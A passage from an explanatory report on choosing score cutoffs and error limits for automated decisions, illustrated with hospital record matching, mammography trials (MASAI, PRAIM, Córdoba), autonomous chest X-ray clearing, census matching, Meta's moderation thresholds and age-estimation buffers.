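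Different alarms detected different changes. Alarms based on confidence or unfamiliar inputs almost never detected a new mix of answers, because each case still looked ordinary. A test that counted how often the model gave each answer detected 95% of these changes with the small model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. But it gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, although it was designed for 5%. The hospital could similarly count its automatic merges, which would fall from 200 a day to 36 if duplicates became rare.

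A stricter cutoff after an alarm usually helped, but often not enough. On general-knowledge questions, it reduced the share of streams over the error limit from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. When half the requests fitted none of the specific options, the small model did worse with the stricter cutoff, as its coverage fell from 14% to 5% and the share of streams over the limit rose from 20% to 38%.

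Saeed and colleagues also removed the right answer from some lists, so every choice was wrong. Their full system still picked an answer from about 60% of these lists. An alarm should therefore send a sample of cases to people for labelling, even if it also tightens the cutoffs.

### People who learn the cutoffs

A score can stop working when people change their behavior in response to it. Suppose registration clerks learn that two records merge automatically when the Social Security numbers agree. A clerk who thinks a patient is already on file might copy the number from the old record to avoid a review. The software would then treat the clerk's guess as independent evidence, and if the guess was wrong, it would give two different patients' records a high score and merge them. Fraudsters have a stronger motive to manipulate a score, since one who finds the cutoff can keep each payment's score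 just below it.

The hospital can check whether unusually many pairs score just above 0.98 and few score just below. It can also give the exact cutoffs to auditors but not to the people who enter data. Random audits protect better, because nobody can keep a pair out of the random sample by changing how they fill in a form.

### New versions of the software

A vendor's update can push the error rate over the limit even if the new version is as accurate as the old one. Suppose it raises scores slightly, so that half the pairs in range E now score above 0.98. If the hospital keeps the same cutoffs, the accept band grows from 200 pairs to 350, and its false merges rise from 2 to about 11, or 3.1% of the band.

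Each set of cutoffs should therefore apply to only one version of the software. The hospital can first run a new version in the background, without letting it decide anything, and compare its scores with the old ones. Gao and colleagues ran their system this way for three weeks before it went live, and they require later versions to pass the same kind of test. Old audit labels cover every score range, so the hospital can use them, with their weights, to search for new cutoffs. It can then test those cutoffs on fresh labels.

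Setting a new cutoff from a small sample is risky. Saeed and colleagues trained two models on several new tasks in turn and set a new cutoff for each task using 160 labelled cases. The small model then had an error rate of 11.6% on its original tasks, over the 10% limit. On financial news, the two models answered only 1.2% and 7.3% of cases and got 40% and 27% of those wrong, though these error rates are based on only about 5 and 22 answers.

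### What an outside auditor should ask for

An auditor should be able to recalculate the error rates from the hospital's records instead of trusting its reports. Gao and colleagues log the software version, score, cutoff, route and time for each case, together with the source of any label and the probability of an audit. The auditor should ask for these and for:

- the written error limits, with the dates of any changes
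- the method and random numbers used to draw each audit sample
- every case that was drawn but never labelled
- each change of cutoff, with the data and reasons behind it
- every alarm and what the hospital did about it
- error and review rates for each group of patients that the limits cover

If staff leave the difficult audit cases unlabelled, the labelled ones are no longer a random sample. The auditor can count every skipped case as an error and check whether the band still passes. The auditor should also draw a few hundred decisions independently and have other people label them.

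### When to close a band

The hospital should decide before launch what will close a band. Reasons include an audit alarm, an unannounced software update, a sudden change in the number of automatic merges, or a backlog that stops the audits. A new clinic is a reason to close both bands, but only for that clinic.

Closing the accept band sends staff 200 more pairs a day, which adds only about 13 hours of daily work. After five days the hospital has 1,000 new labels. If at most 12 of those merges would have been false, the hospital can be 95% confident that the band's error rate is below the 2% limit, and can reopen it. If the band fails, the hospital can use these labels to choose a stricter cutoff and the next week's labels to test it. Each retest should be stricter than the last, because repeated tests give a band that exceeds the limit more chances to pass.

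The reject band is too large to send entirely to staff, because reviewing its 8,000 pairs a day would take more than 500 hours. The hospital can narrow the band by lowering the cutoff, but even sending range B to staff would take 133 hours a day and require more than doubling the review team. If the hospital can't find enough reviewers, it can review the highest-scoring pairs in B and mark the rest as possible duplicates.

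## Results from medical screening, record matching, moderation and age checks

The hospital in the example automates both answers, but most real systems with published results automate only one. Software may clear a normal X-ray but leave diagnosis to a doctor, and an age check may let an obvious adult through but ask everyone else for a document. In the two largest studies of breast screening, the software changed how much human reading each scan got but didn't decide any cases by itself.

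### Sweden's MASAI trial: one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one reader. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, scaled so that about a tenth of scans fell at each level. The table shows who read the scans and what they found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

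| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(Another 306 scans got no score, and radiologists read them in the usual way.)

The radiologists could see the score. For scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to look at only after a first reading. They were also told to recall women with scores in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

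In the control group, two readers examined each woman's screening images without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all 105,915 women in the analysis.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
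| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. This design can't save much more than half, because every scan still gets one reader. The saving in hours is less certain, since the trial didn't measure reading time.

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Triage alone probably didn't cause this. Lång and colleagues cite an older analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader should lower detection slightly. The gain more likely came from the AI's marks and from radiologists knowing the score. The trial tested triage, marks and scores together, so it can't separate their effects.

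### What MASAI's error limits covered

The researchers decided in advance that, after 80,000 women had enrolled, they could stop the trial if screening in the AI group had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. This was a loose limit, since the screening programme normally found about 5 per 1,000. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

The second limit was on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The AI group could have at most 20% more of these than the control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.18, and its upper end is just below the limit of 1.20. This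 doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the calculation is:

- with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
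- without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused harm, finding them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. It is somewhat reassuring that each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three reports had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

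### Could the software have decided alone?

As a rough estimate from MASAI's figures, if the software had cleared every scan scored 1–7 without a radiologist, it would have decided 76% of cases and missed 6 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found, or 2.5%. Only 0.02% of the cleared scans would have been known errors.

The true error rate would be higher, because these six are only the cancers a single radiologist noticed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software version in which 87–90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. More than half of the interval cancers therefore came from scans that MASAI would have given to one reader. To estimate the error rate among scans scored 1–7, we would need to know how many interval cancers came from that group.

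Automating decisions at the top of the scale would have worked much worse. The software flagged 490 of these women as extra-high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought back all 490, raising false alarms in this group from 53 to as many as 354. A score can therefore be very good at finding people who need attention and still not be accurate enough to automate the decision.

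All the scans came from one reading centre, one make of scanner and one AI product. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced. The software dates from 2021, but the researchers planned to store the mammograms so that newer versions can be tested against the known outcomes. Such a test can measure how well a new version ranks the scans, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

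### Germany's PRAIM study: a "normal" tag and a safety net

PRAIM put software into routine screening at 12 German sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, scored each scan from 0 to 1 and treated it in one of three ways:

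- It tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list.
- It gave the scans in the middle no label.
- For the most suspicious scans, it did nothing unless the radiologist called the scan clear. It then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal. The alert, called a safety net, appeared only after they had made their own judgment, which avoids some of the deference to software that other reading studies have found. The normal tag lacks this protection because radiologists could see it from the start.

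The company had used older German scans to set the cutoffs so that about 60% would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In the study, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

| Among 260,739 women in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| Suspicious enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the scan clear and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled as a result | 541 |
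| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each of these 204 cancers, which made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of them without an alert.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their planned analysis.

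| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment gives most weight to radiologists who read many scans both ways, and it corrected the bias in simulations. The increase in cancers found appears with or without the adjustment, but it is much smaller without it. The finding on recalls reverses direction without the adjustment, so it deserves less confidence. MASAI didn't have this problem because a computer assigned the women at random.

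### Cancers behind the "normal" tag

Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 scans tagged normal, which is 0.017% of those scans and 1.6% of all the cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% with full reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

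This is a simulation, and it has the same weakness as the calculation for MASAI. It counts a cancer as missed only if a radiologist found it, and the paper had no data yet on interval cancers. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if the easy ones were removed.

The tag may have affected what radiologists found. Among scans tagged normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for these scans and 30 seconds for unlabelled ones. But they recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged scans in the AI group (1.2%) than in the control group (1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they simply trusted the tag. With only 45 cancers and no random assignment, the gap in cancers found could be due to chance or to which radiologists chose the AI viewer. It is still a reason to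 audit such scans with readers who can't see the tag.

The product went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. The results therefore describe a system that changed over time, as most operators' systems will.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish trial in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a partly autonomous method in Córdoba's screening programme. The software labelled low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial also had every scan read in the ordinary way, so each woman served as her own comparison and the ordinary readers could find cancers in scans the software had labelled normal.

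AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the results for 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, more than the maximum possible with MASAI's method. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found.

Clearing scans can't increase the number of cancers found, so the gain in detection must have come from the AI support on the scans that radiologists did read. A programme could therefore have a higher overall detection rate and still miss cancers among the scans it clears, so it should report those misses separately from the overall rate.

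Researchers in such studies often choose cutoffs for the workload they produce. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists a simulation that cleared scans with scores of up to 3 because this would remove about half of them. The researchers chose another cutoff to produce as many joint discussions between radiologists as ordinary double reading does. The cutoffs in MASAI and PRAIM also correspond to fixed shares of scans. As in Chow's version of the problem, such cutoffs fix the amount of review rather than the error rate.

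Sánchez describes a trial of software that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These results met the targets set in advance for the US regulator.

### Chest X-rays cleared without a radiologist

Reading chest X-rays is the most developed case of software giving a final medical answer by itself. The software looks for X-rays with nothing wrong and reports them as normal. A radiologist reads all the others, so the software never makes the final decision that an X-ray is abnormal.

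*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, and the table shows seven of them. The last column is the band error, calculated from the review's counts. Most of those counts are approximate because the reviewers had to reconstruct them from published accuracy figures.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays caught | Abnormal among those cleared |
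|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 66.7% | 0.10% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Health checks, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Hospitals and local doctors, England | 993 | 39.3% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 97.6% | 5.0% |
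| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 99.1% | 7.7% |

The first and last rows show why one error rate isn't enough. The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but abnormal X-rays were so rare that only one in a thousand of those it cleared was abnormal. The Danish software caught almost every abnormal X-ray, but 72% of the X-rays in its test were abnormal, so its few misses made up 7.7% of the small group it cleared. A hospital can't expect the band error from a health-check programme to hold in its emergency department.

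(The review gives the Danish share cleared as 28%. That is the share of *normal* X-rays that the software cleared, 120 of 429. With 10 abnormal ones, it cleared 130 of 1,529 in total.)

The review's most impressive result is hard to believe as it stands. In a Russian study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, the software cleared 54.8% and reportedly caught 99.9% of abnormal X-rays with no false alarms. This would mean that 45% of people at routine check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives a usual range of 1–20%. Most likely, the study counted every X-ray the software passed on to a doctor as abnormal. The count of 290 errors among the cleared X-rays may be right, but the absence of false alarms probably isn't a real measurement. Vasilev also led that study. The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, but rates five of its 11 studies as having a high risk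 of bias.

### Approval and use

The Danish software in the table is ChestLink, from Oxipit. AuntMinnie reports that it received a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, in March 2022. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas has used it for preventive check-ups, so that healthy people can go home soon after the X-ray. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. Having radiologists read a random sample of those the software clears would reveal more about its safety than another test on selected hospital images.

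Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that letting AI clear X-rays on its own is illegal in the UK, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. They see a case for changing this, because an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. But they note that in studies with cutoffs strict enough to catch over 99% of abnormal X-rays, AI cleared only 28–67% of normal ones. They also warn that hospitals would lose their usual way of finding errors, in which one radiologist checks another's reports, and suggest a random audit of the cleared X-rays to replace it.

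The definition of "normal" affects every figure in this field. An old rib fracture or signs of long-standing lung disease may count as abnormal in one study and normal in another. Nash and colleagues want the profession to agree on a definition before anyone uses the software this way. Without one, a vendor could raise both its coverage and its measured accuracy by counting more minor findings as normal.

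Radiologists miss things too, so the software's errors should also be compared with theirs. A 2024 study of 1,961 patients, announced by RSNA, a North American radiology society, examined how many unremarkable X-rays software could clear without increasing diagnostic errors. Using radiologists' error rate as the limit is sensible when people can't agree on an absolute one, but it requires independent experts to judge both the software and the original reports.

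### Census matching

When the US Census Bureau matches records from its follow-up survey to the census to estimate the undercount, a program accepts the highest-scoring pairs, so clerks only have to look for matches among the remaining people. The Bureau may send interviewers back to resolve doubtful cases.

According to a summary of this work, the number of clerks fell from 3,000 to 600 and then to 200 as computer matching improved, and the false-match rate fell each time. These figures suggest a large saving in labor, but they are weak evidence about any one pair of cutoffs. The number of clerks depends on the number of records and the time available, as well as on coverage. Better data, clerical software and training could also have lowered the false-match rate.

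Belin's study of the 1986 test census is better evidence on errors, because it compared the program's matches with known answers. But it measured errors only among accepted matches, so it is not evidence that rejecting pairs automatically would have been equally safe.

The Bureau's use of clerks for unmatched people makes sense because when the program misses a match, the census appears to have missed a person, and the estimate of the undercount becomes too high. A false match hides someone the census did miss, which lowers the estimate. The two errors partly cancel out in the total, so an accurate total wouldn't prove that the individual matches were right. In a hospital, the errors don't cancel out, because each harms a different patient.

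### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In content moderation, the score estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and the two automatic decisions are to remove the post or leave it up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not publish its cutoffs.

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would require much higher confidence before removing a post. Meta had been removing millions of posts a day, and he said 10–20% of these removals may have been mistakes. The company would keep searching automatically for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but would wait for users to report less serious ones.

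In terms of the hospital example, Meta raised its upper cutoff. Many of the posts that no longer qualified for removal stayed up without going to a reviewer, so the change mostly moved cases from being removed automatically to being left up automatically. This costs less than adding reviewers, but it leaves more harmful posts up in exchange for fewer wrongful removals.

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a surge in such posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

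The share of removals that were correct is a better measure of accuracy than the number of mistakes, which can fall simply because a platform removes fewer posts. If it removes half as many and 15% are still mistakes, the number of mistakes also halves. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Less than 10% and 13% were therefore wrong, which is near the low end of Kaplan's earlier range. These figures cover removals in general, so they don't give the error rate for automatic removals.

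The figures on harmful content come from samples of what people viewed, so they resemble an audit of the posts that stayed up. They weight each post by its views, so a harmful message that only its victim saw hardly counts. They also don't show what share of harmful posts the system missed. To measure that, Meta would have to compare the harmful posts still up with those it removed, counting both the same way.

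Nobody can tell how much of the change in harmful content was due to the new policy, because Meta didn't publish a comparison with similar users under the old rules. News events and changes in how reviewers label the samples can also change the figures.

### Error rates in EU transparency reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The law allows different ways of calculating this rate, so it may not match the band error. A platform may, for example, count the automatic removals that it later reversed after an appeal.

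The share of removals reversed on appeal can be far below the true error rate. Suppose 15% of automatic removals are wrong, and one in ten of those errors is reversed on appeal. The platform would then reverse only 1.5% of its removals. Making appeals harder would lower this figure further without making the software more accurate. A random audit of removals doesn't have this problem.

Appeals also provide little information about posts that the software left up, because people who never saw a harmful post can't report it and those who shared it have no reason to. A rate of reversed removals therefore isn't comparable with a rate from a random sample, and figures from two platforms are comparable only if both platforms used the same method.

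### Buffers in age checks

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age in years from a photograph, and that estimate is the score. Because it can be wrong by several years, a website for adults may accept only people whose estimated age is well over 18 and ask the others for an identity document. The gap between the legal age and the cutoff is called a buffer. Shops also use a buffer when they ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25.

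The US standards agency NIST tested six algorithms in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* (2024). On a set of visa photographs, the best algorithm had an average error of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 for the best one in NIST's 2014 test. No algorithm was best on every kind of photograph, and errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

The next table uses an average error of 3.1 years to calculate roughly what a buffer does. It assumes that age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age. These are calculated figures, not NIST's measurements at each cutoff.

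| Accept from an estimated age of | Buffer | 17-year-olds accepted | 22-year-olds asked for a document | 30-year-olds asked for a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 3 years | 15% | 40% | 1% |
| 23 | 5 years | 6% | 60% | 4% |
| 25 | 7 years | 2% | 78% | 10% |

With no buffer, the software would accept two in five 17-year-olds. A seven-year buffer reduces this to one in 50, but most 22-year-olds then need to show a document. Algorithms that are more accurate on young faces would do better. The software would accept more children if large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, or if it overestimates the age of some groups.

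The band error also depends on who visits the site, and would be much higher on one popular with teenagers. A regulator that wants to protect children should therefore limit the share of children of each age who are accepted.

### When the cutoff is 16

Australia tested age-check products before its minimum age of 16 for many social media accounts took effect in December 2025. The government's Age Assurance Technology Trial found that facial age estimation wrongly classified 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds as under 16. These figures cover only people who are old enough. To judge how well each product protects children, we also need the share of 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds it accepts at the same cutoff.

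A buffer works less well at 16 than at 18. Most adults who look young can show a driving licence, but many 16-year-olds have no photo identification. If a platform accepted only people who looked at least 19, it would send most 16- and 17-year-olds to a check that some couldn't complete. Australian law also forbids platforms from making a government document the only option. Platforms therefore need another way to decide these cases, such as a parent's confirmation or evidence from how someone has used the account.

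In the UK, where pornography sites have had to check ages since July 2025, the regulator Ofcom describes the use of a "challenge age" above 18 for facial estimates. This is simpler because the buffer falls on adults. In 2026 the two countries therefore use similar software under quite different conditions, and an error rate measured at one age limit is a poor guide to the error rate at the other.

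A child can pass the document check with an older sibling's licence, or have someone else sit in front of the camera for the facial estimate. Tests on genuine photographs don't measure either kind of cheating, so the error rate of the whole process could be much higher than the software's, especially once teenagers learn which method works.

### Comparing the evidence

The table compares the cases on three points. A limit counts as set in advance only if someone outside the organisation could have checked the results against it.

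| Case | Error limit set in advance | Errors measured among automatic decisions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes, on detection and interval cancers | Not applicable, since people read every scan | Random assignment |
| PRAIM | Margins for detection and recalls, but a revised analysis | In simulation only, from cancers that radiologists found | Control group without random assignment |
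| Córdoba mammograms | Yes, for a comparison with ordinary reading | Ordinary readers checked the cleared scans | Both methods on the same women |
| Chest X-rays | Varies by study | Yes, against doctors' readings of varying quality | Usually none |
| Census matching | The operator could enter one, but the actual rate differed | Yes for accepted matches, in Belin's test | Earlier censuses, or known answers |
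| Meta | No numerical limit published | Removals and sampled views, with no separate rate for automation | Before and after only |
| Age checks | Depends on the regulator or website | In tests, but rarely on people using a live service | Known ages in tests |

MASAI has the strongest comparison but no automatic decisions, so it can't show that software working alone is safe. The chest X-ray software works alone, but most of its supporting studies compared its answers with doctors' readings of old images and didn't follow what happened to patients. The Córdoba trial comes closest to providing the missing evidence, because it tested automatic clearing on new patients while ordinary readers checked every scan.

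The same design would suit a hospital that matches patient records. For the first few months, staff could continue to decide every pair while the software recorded its own decisions, which staff would not see. This would save no work at first, but the hospital would learn the software's error rate in all three bands before merging any records automatically.
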